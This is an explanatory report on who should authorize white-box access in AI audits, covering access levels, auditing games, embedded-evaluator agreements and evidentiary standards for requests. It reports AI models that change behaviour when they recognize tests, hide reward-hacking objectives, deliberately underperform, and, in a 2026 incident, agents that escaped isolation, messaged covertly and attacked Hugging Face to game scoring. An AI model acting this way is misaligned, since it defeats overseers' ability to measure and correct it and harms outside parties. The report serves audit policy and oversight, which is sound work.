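# Who should authorize escalation to white-box access in AI model audits

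## White-box access and what it means to authorize it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, usually by people outside the company that developed it, to find out what risks the system poses and whether the developer's claims about it are true. The developer holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Many audits examine only the model's answers, but sometimes those answers can't settle a question and the auditor asks to look inside the model. An escalation moves an audit already under way to a deeper level of access. The authorizing body is the person or institution whose decision makes an escalation binding on the developer.

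Most published work concerns how much access auditors need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which auditors seek more access and companies resist. Far less has been written about who should settle it.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses three terms from software testing to describe how much access an auditor has to an AI system. An auditor might, for example, want to know whether a model is concealing skill at breaking into computer systems.

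With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The auditor gives the model a few hundred break-in exercises with known solutions, words the request several ways, and scores the answers.

With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as output probabilities, logs or reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers). The auditor can take an exercise the model failed and read off the probability it gave to the correct solution. If that probability is 2 percent, an auditor with only black-box access would need about fifty attempts on average to see the solution once. An attacker with a thousand attempts would see it about twenty times.

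With white-box access, the auditor can examine a model's weights and activations (the values the network computes between input and output) or run analyses on them. For example, the auditor can record activations while the model answers honestly and while it follows an instruction to deceive, train a small classifier (a probe) to tell the two apart, and run the probe on the exercises the model failed.

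Auditors can do white-box analysis without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement allows everything that full white-box access does except copying. A rule can therefore authorize the analysis while forbidding the transfer, which leaves developers and auditors with less to disagree about.

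Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, turn these depths into a scale of three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The scale also covers how much information evaluators get about the model and how much time they have to work on it. They match each level to one meaning of "appropriate" access in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. This is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

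| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release, including versions without safety training; read reasoning traces; switch safety filters on and off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, safeguards in place, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
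| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train it further on the auditor's own data, change how it samples, read output probabilities and filter responses | Also tool configurations and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and alter activations and training signals, train it further with a custom objective, test the filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

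Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model with a large jump in capabilities whose release depends on the evaluation. In January 2026 they wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, so anyone drafting a rule for AL3 has very few examples to follow.

Sources also define the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues put reasoning traces at the black-box level, although a trace fits the grey-box definition better. They count further training on the auditor's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access. Sources differ most on training data. Casper and colleagues place it in a separate category of "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and internal documents, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026)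 includes it in white-box access. An order that grants only "white-box access" therefore leaves room for dispute about whether the auditor may open the training records, so it is safer to list the items covered.

### Why an audit may have to go deeper partway through

The case for white-box access often depends on what shallower tests find, or suspiciously fail to find, though an auditor could request full access from the start. Shallower tests may miss a problem because a model can recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first anecdote of this awareness to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which speculated during a task that somebody had planted an odd sentence to check its attention. The same paper cites an earlier benchmark in which nine frontier models had to separate tests from real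 use across 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the reasoning traces of OpenAI's model o3. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell a safe model from one that behaves safely because it has recognized the test. The o3 result supports giving auditors more than black-box access, but not necessarily white-box access, because researchers can edit reasoning traces without access to the weights.

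The argument for white-box access proper is that a model can recognize a test without writing that down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview found written signs of test recognition at a rate of 0.8 percent and unwritten signs, read from the activations, at 6.5 percent. Both figures come from the developer, and an outside auditor would have needed white-box access to check the second. Asking the model afterwards is not a substitute, because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the reply does not reveal whether the model recognized the test while it was answering the original prompt.

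*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could detect test recognition in the activations of all six open-weight models it covered, with best scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Those scores are enough to justify suspicion but fall well short of proof. Apollo Research, an evaluator that would itself receive the access, nevertheless wants auditors to have activations by default wherever test recognition can reasonably be suspected, even if a model seldom mentions it. On that view, both high and low rates of written recognition justify escalation, which would leave an authorizing body little to decide.

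### The 2025 auditing game

A second reason for white-box access is that some aims barely show in a model's ordinary behaviour. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit known quirks of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. One such quirk was giving higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation. They also trained the model to conceal what it was doing. Four teams then had to find the planted objective without being told what it was.

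Goyal and colleagues summarize the outcome this way: a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that several teams succeeded, that their success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data", and that the team without data failed.

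This is the most direct evidence that depth of access determines what an audit finds, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which it needed, though the Google DeepMind account suggests it was the data. If that is right, authorizing access only to weights and activations could leave out what made the difference.

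Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on an openly available one. After they trained the copy to conceal its objective, simple black-box methods almost never got it to reveal that objective. They found a feature, a recurring pattern of activation inside the network, that fired when the model exploited the graders' quirks. They did not run a second auditing game, and they say they do not know whether the feature would have led a team to the hidden objective. The original model revealed a little more. Marks and colleagues reported that two unusual prompting techniques brought out information about the quirks in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples.

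*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which the auditors did worse. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first phase the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and run probes on the activations. It classified one model correctly, missed one of the two underperformers and accused all three innocent models. In the second phase the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. The probes pointed to deception in one underperforming model across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless oddities, such as double negatives, that the opposing team had planted. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperformers, though it sometimes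 raised the scores of innocent models too. An authorizing body therefore cannot assume that deeper access will settle whether a model is underperforming deliberately, and someone must be able to contest the false accusations that may result.

### What the developer puts at risk

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and training signals makes a model easier to reverse-engineer, in the worst case enough to recover its weights, and that output probabilities alone can reveal its size and architecture. Audits can also expose trade secrets. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and records of how a company selects its training data are valuable to a rival. Auditors' findings about weak points in safety filters would help an attacker if leaked.

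White-box access can also expose third parties. Goyal and colleagues list personal and private information among the things model access can reveal, and training records and usage logs can contain what users typed. When a developer refuses access on these grounds, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the concern is sound or a convenient excuse.

Charnock and colleagues judge that safeguards can probably contain the risks: analysis through an interface or on the developer's premises, accounts that expire, and a log of everything the auditor does. Other industries use such measures routinely. For white-box access to closed models, their judgement rests on the comparison with those industries, because they say nobody had tried it.

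### Four acts and three sources of authority

An escalation involves four acts, and a rule can assign each to a different party. First, the auditor requests access, stating what it wants to see and why. Second, the authorizing body makes a decision that binds the developer. Third, someone opens the interface or the room to the auditor, who runs the analysis. Finally, someone reviews whether the decision was sound and whether the auditor stayed within its terms.

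Arguments about "who controls access" often conflate authorizing access, providing it, and using it. A developer that loses the power to authorize access can still delay the work, because its own engineers have to build the interface. An embedded evaluator, an outside auditor with employee-like access inside a developer for an extended period, may be well placed to carry out an analysis but have no power to order one. Rules also differ in when the decision is reviewed. Under prior authorization, nobody opens the model until the authorizing body has agreed. Later review lets access begin sooner and corrects mistakes afterwards, but it cannot undo the leak of a secret.

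Authority to bind a developer can come from a contract, a domestic statute or a treaty. In a contract, the developer agrees in advance that the auditor or a neutral person may order deeper access. That power is limited to the signed terms, and the developer can decline to sign the next agreement. A statute binds developers within a country's jurisdiction whether or not they consent, and it can attach penalties to refusal. However, a statutory duty to test models is weaker than a power to order access. The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, does not specify what that means in practice.

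Treaties bind states, so an international inspectorate could reach a private developer only through its host state, which would normally need a domestic law requiring the company to give inspectors access. International inspection with white-box access to AI models remains a proposal, and the evidence for how it might work comes from treaties on other subjects.

### Four measures for comparing authorizing bodies

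Speed is the number of hours between the authorizing body receiving the request and the auditor being able to run the first analysis, even if the decision is signed earlier. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, compared with the 20 business days in the EU Code. An escalation that took three working days would use up more than half of a five-day audit and about a seventh of a twenty-day one. The slowest plausible case should count for more than the average, because a developer with something to hide is the most likely to contest the request.

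Resistance to capture means that the decider does not come to serve the party it oversees. Motives are hard to observe, so the practical check is to identify who pays the decider, who appoints it, and who can dismiss it. If the developer, or an industry body that developers control, has any of these roles, it has a way to pressure the decider, even if it has never done so.

Political blocking occurs when members of the deciding body stop a justified request for reasons unrelated to its merits. The relevant measure is the size of the smallest group that can stop a request. Suppose a council has fifteen members and an inspection needs ten votes in favour. Six members can stop it by withholding their votes. Changing the default so that the inspection goes ahead unless ten members vote against it raises that number to ten. If a single official must sign and faces no deadline, that official can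 block the request alone.

An authorizing body scores well on accountability if it must explain both refusals and approvals in writing, within a fixed time, to somebody who can overturn them. The reasons need not be public, since they may contain the secrets at stake. A body that can refuse by staying silent scores badly, even if its members are distinguished.

These measures conflict. One person can answer within hours but is the easiest to pressure, while a large council with a high approval threshold may be expensive to bribe but easy to deadlock.

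### The two errors

Every rule for authorizing escalation will sometimes block a justified request or allow an unjustified one. Whether a request was justified depends on what the parties knew when they made and decided it, so an auditor who had good grounds was right to ask even if they found nothing. These errors differ from the false negatives and false positives that Charnock and colleagues discuss, in which an audit misses a dangerous capability or overstates it.

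With the same quality of information, a rule for granting white-box access can reduce wrongful refusals only by accepting more wrongful grants, and vice versa. In an invented example, thirty of a hundred requests are justified. A strict decider grants fifteen requests, fourteen of them justified, and so refuses sixteen good requests and grants one bad one. A lenient decider grants sixty, including twenty-eight good ones, and so refuses two good requests and grants thirty-two bad ones. Moving from strict to lenient therefore prevents fourteen wrongful refusals but adds thirty-one wrongful grants, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal does more than about 2.2 times the harm of a wrongful grant. The relative harm depends on the type of access, because a wrongful grant does far less harm if the auditor can run a probe through a monitored interface than if the auditor takes away a copy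 of the weights.

Wrongly granting white-box access harms the developer first, and the developer will notice a leak and complain. If access is wrongly refused, the harm falls mainly on the people exposed to an undetected danger, and the error may never come to light because nobody sees what the analysis would have found. A decision-maker that wants to avoid complaints will therefore lean towards refusal, even if it has no financial ties to a developer.

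## The present default: the developer decides what auditors may see

Outside the European Union, where regulators have new powers to demand access, an AI auditor sees what its contract with the developer allows. An auditor who wants to see more has to ask the developer, which can refuse. Government testers have also depended on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the American and British bodies that test AI models as voluntary agreements. Developers do consent to a good deal of access. OpenAI reports that outside teams have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4.

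A serious incident does not automatically give outsiders more access. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition covers little beyond death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Because this happened during an evaluation, the law did not require a report. The only outside investigation happened because OpenAI agreed to it.

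### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the investigators' findings and describes in unusual detail the terms on which OpenAI let them investigate.

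Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises themselves contributed to the bad behaviour. METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out several of METR's other questions. The investigators could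 not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also off limits. Everything outside the period from 26 June to 13 July was off limits too, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

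The investigators' access does not fit neatly on a scale from black-box to white-box. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which is grey-box material, but they could not query the main model behind the attack, so they lacked even black-box access to it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it also made one of the excluded questions harder to answer, since finding out what a model would do in other circumstances normally requires running it in them.

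OpenAI was more generous with data and computing power. It gave the investigators free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, to help them read the transcripts. It also raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the third, and switched off safety filters that had got in their way. Goyal and colleagues tested when extra data and compute can make up for missing access. They found that extra data and compute helped an auditor more than deeper access did in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, but that access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. These audits were simulated, and the models in both tests were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. Still, the result suggests that more data is a fair substitute for more access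 in some audits, but a poor one when the auditor has to check the developer's honesty.

The return visits show how escalation works when the developer decides. For the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They told the company in their reports that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a term that recurred in the messages, was a stage in a joint project. It turned out to be the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. OpenAI widened access when the auditors explained what was missing, and the findings improved. But the fuller data arrived on 15 August, ten working days after the first visit ended. That delay equals half the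 testing period in the EU Code.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty of these, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they flag it. Readers cannot check this statement, but they are better off having it.

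METR took no fee, but the three investigators admit they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Auditors rarely document this kind of pressure on themselves. Refusing payment does not remove it, because the developer still decides whether there will be another investigation and who will carry it out.

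### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Employees can look up a lot without negotiating for each item. If evaluators really had that kind of access, most requests for escalation would never arise.

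Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators are independent. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control.
2. Developers embed several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
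3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Developers do not retaliate for unflattering findings, and funding continues in spite of them.
5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

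The signatories include staff of METR and Transluce, two organizations that stood to receive such access, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. The letter's fifth condition covers the systems "relevant" to an evaluation, but the signatories don't say who decides what is relevant when the developer and the evaluator disagree, so a developer could accept all five conditions and still settle every such dispute itself.

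OpenAI soon published its own requirements for outside assessors. On 22 September, it set out four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

### The four agreements of November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's terms, as thezvi quotes them, with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for Apollo, the account in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

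| Assessor | Task | Access granted | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months: do models try to subvert their developer's controls, and would anyone notice? | Queries to selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; reasoning traces; flagged behaviours | Two reports. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
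| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sampling from that run's checkpoints; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks: how good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions. No public results on internal-only models |
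| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of model internals with Goodfire's own tools | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |

Only Goodfire's agreement clearly includes access to the model's internals. At the start of the year, Charnock and colleagues had found no external evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, so this may be among the first cases. It is an odd precedent for auditing, though, because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If OpenAI is also a significant customer, Goodfire would not meet the Forum's first condition. According to the published descriptions, the three assessors whose main job is to report to the public have grey-box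 access and some training records.

Transluce explains most clearly how its access can expand. Its staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

METR can set its own priorities and change its methods within the training run it agreed on with OpenAI, but it needs a new agreement to move on to other runs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal. In October, METR said that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI and METR have not yet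 settled the scope of a second, broader assessment.

Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Within those limits, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it looks bad, but an evaluator cannot check that promise without reading what was withheld. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, with "deep access" promised but barely explained.

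When OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. The committee comes closest to being an arbiter in these agreements, but Transluce doesn't mention a deadline for an answer or say that the committee can order access. If each of the three stages took a week, half the six-week pilot would be over before Transluce had a final answer.

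Apollo's remedy for missing access is to disclose it publicly. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot, and Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. This gives OpenAI a reason to avoid petty refusals. But if OpenAI has something serious to hide, a sentence about missing access in an evaluator's report will usually harm it less than the evidence would.

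### What employees may tell an evaluator

Evaluators can't ask for a dataset or an internal test unless they know it exists, and often only employees can tell them. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can propose names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

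In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says employees help an evaluator find blind spots. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

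These rules became more contentious because OpenAI dismissed three safety employees shortly before it announced the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that the three had improperly shared information in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

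The three former employees say that OpenAI is backing away from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni says that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access in the week of the dismissal. Balesni recalls asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already committed the company. Korbak calls the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly.

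Both accounts can be true. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, and the remaining staff may still conclude that speaking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired. An auditor who depends on staff to learn what to request would then ask for less, even though nobody had refused a request.

### The case for leaving the decision to the developer

The developer suffers much of the harm from a leak, and it knows better than any outsider which systems hold customers' data or could give an attacker a way in. Someone who wouldn't suffer that harm may grant too much access.

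Developers can also act fast. OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of the July investigation and began it the same day, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. The investigators praised the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

Voluntary terms have also produced deep access. In these agreements OpenAI gave outsiders access to unreleased models, raw reasoning, training records and, for Goodfire, model internals, and it intends to give Transluce broader access in a follow-up early in 2027. Compelling access might even backfire. If inviting an auditor exposed a developer to orders it could not refuse, the developer might stop inviting auditors and tell them less. METR's investigators had a similar worry about how their own conduct would affect future invitations. Nobody has tested this for AI, and the concern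 is much weaker if the law requires the audit itself.

But OpenAI agreed to all this under a good deal of pressure. The breach had alarmed the public, and California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. OpenAI had also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included independent assessments of its safety controls. It cited that accord when it announced the agreements but, as thezvi notes, did not mention Altman's broader pledge. So the agreements are weak evidence of what developers would volunteer without such pressure. A developer that grants access under pressure can also narrow it at the next renewal, when the pressure may have eased.

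### Refusals that outsiders cannot see

Many of developers' refusals come before an audit starts. METR's narrower scope is public knowledge because METR had published its proposal and OpenAI chose to mention the difference. If the two sides had settled the scope in private, the same agreement would have looked generous.

Transluce's promise to publish every request and its outcome is the best remedy in any of the four agreements, and other contracts could easily copy it. But a record of requests leaves out whatever the evaluator decided not to ask for. If an evaluator wanted twenty items but requested only the five it expected OpenAI to grant, its report would show no refusals. An evaluator might do this because it hopes for a second contract or because it has no time for disputes in a six-week pilot. Evaluators could make the record more informative by publishing a list of what they need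 before negotiations begin, as METR did.

Limits on publication can also keep findings from the public. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, although its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If METR's investigators had worked under Transluce's terms, they could have told the committee what they learned about that model, but not the public.

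## What a request for deeper access should contain, and the test it should meet

If an auditor writes only "we need white-box access," the authorizing body cannot judge the request and must either trust the auditor or refuse. No standard form exists for such a request. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British security think tank RUSI, found no shared international standard for outside access and described access decisions as ad hoc. The EU AI Act specifies what the European Commission must state when it requests access for itself, but this doesn't help an auditor working under a contract.

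### Six fields

A usable request would have six fields. The list is a proposal, though several of its details come from published work on access.

A request should first state the claim under audit in a form that could be shown to be false. For example, "The model's score on this hacking test reflects its full ability" is specific enough for whoever decides on the request to judge whether the access would help check it, while "The model is safe" is too vague.

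The request should then describe the finding that prompted it: what the auditor ran, how many times, what happened, and which innocent explanations the auditor has ruled out. The auditor should attach the transcripts so that a technical adviser can check them.

The request should be most detailed about the access sought. The auditor should name the checkpoint, because Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation, and because a developer could otherwise satisfy the order with a different version. The auditor should also name each operation, since the access levels alone can be disputed. Charnock and colleagues' detailed list classes observing activations as grey-box access and altering them as white-box. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put raw reasoning traces one level higher. A request to "read activations at two layers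 for these 600 transcripts" is clear however the access is classified. This part of the request should also say where the work will happen and how long it will take.

The requester uses the fourth field to explain why less access would not be enough, and the fifth to set out security measures: who will see the material, where they will keep it and when they will delete it.

The request should end with a deadline and the reason for it. Evaluators usually need extra time to make use of deeper access, and with three weeks or less they can rarely design new methods or rerun failed tests, according to Charnock and colleagues. The auditor should therefore set the deadline by counting back from the last day on which a finding could still change a decision, such as whether to release the model. If the decider knows that date, it also knows the consequences of a delay.

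### How strong the grounds must be

A rule could require anything from no grounds to strong evidence. Four standards cover most of that range. The two strictest come from American law on searches, and applying them to AI audits would be new.

Under the weakest test, the auditor gives no reason and the developer must grant deeper access. Because nobody judges the requests, none are wrongly refused, but the number wrongly granted depends entirely on the auditor's restraint. A later reviewer also has no stated reason to check.

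Under a neutral selection rule, a lottery or a criterion fixed in advance decides which audits go deeper. The auditor needs no grounds for suspicion but cannot choose the target. If one model in ten gets a deep audit, a developer that releases five models a year has a 41 percent chance of facing at least one. A lottery can select a model whose outputs show no sign of a hidden problem, which no standard based on evidence can do. But if a lottery is the only route to deeper access, an auditor with excellent grounds will be refused nine times out of ten, so it works better alongside another standard. The results would also show how often white-box methods raise an alarm on models that nobody suspected, and a decider needs that figure to interpret any other alarm.

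To meet the reasonable suspicion standard, an auditor must be able to state specific facts that point to a problem, not just a hunch. Probable cause requires a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, although American courts allow routine inspections of businesses without it if a neutral plan determines which businesses are inspected. Courts have not tied either standard to a percentage. Requiring probable cause instead of reasonable suspicion leads to fewer wrongful grants of access but more wrongful refusals.

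The increase could be large for a model that conceals something. Suppose that one model in twenty hides a capability, and that an output test flags 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. A flagged model then has a 24 percent chance of hiding something, which would meet a reasonable-suspicion standard but probably fall short of probable cause. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flagged the model, the chance would rise to about 65 percent. But a model that recognizes one test may well recognize the next, so the second result may add little. A probable-cause standard therefore gives a developer more protection from inspection when its model is better at hiding capabilities.

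The strictness of the standard should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If leaving a real problem unexamined does *k* times as much harm as needlessly examining a sound model, access is worth granting when the chance of a problem exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 10 percent when *k* is 9 and 50 percent when *k* is 1, so the flagged model, at 24 percent, would meet only the 10 percent threshold. Reasonable suspicion should be enough for reading activations through a monitored interface, where *k* is high, but something closer to probable cause makes sense for a copy of the weights.

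Developers can fairly object that suspicion is easy to manufacture. Apollo Research, for instance, would see grounds for deeper access whether a model often shows signs of recognizing tests or rarely does. A simple safeguard is to require the auditor to write down, before running a test, which result would count against its suspicion.

### Necessity: when less access would do

Under a necessity test, an auditor with a well-founded suspicion must also show that it could not settle the claim without access to the model's internals. The best evidence on this is the November 2026 study by Goyal and colleagues, mentioned in the discussion of the Hugging Face investigation.

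The researchers simulated an auditor with a probe, here a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it had, and how large it was. The lowest level of access gave the probe only the model's answer. The next level gave it the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels gave it the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks. The first two tasks used small classifiers with five input features, so their results may not carry over to large language models.

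In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between how a classifier treated two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can measure from outside. An authorizing body should normally refuse a request for access to internals to check a claim like this, and offer more queries instead.

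Internals were decisive in the second task, which was to catch a developer who had substituted the model's answer to a different input. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data hardly helped.

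But the access an auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. The researchers had chosen substitute answers with confidence levels similar to those of the real ones. When they tried a cruder substitution, the raw score alone was enough to detect it almost perfectly. An auditor should therefore try grey-box access before claiming that only white-box access will catch a dishonest developer.

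In the third task, the probe had to tell lies from honest replies in four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives average scores for the largest probe, on the same scale (1 is perfect).

| Model | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 3,000 transcripts | Six hidden layers added, 3,000 transcripts |
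|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

On average, giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. So an auditor looking for lies has a good case for requesting access to one layer, but a weak case for requesting all of them.

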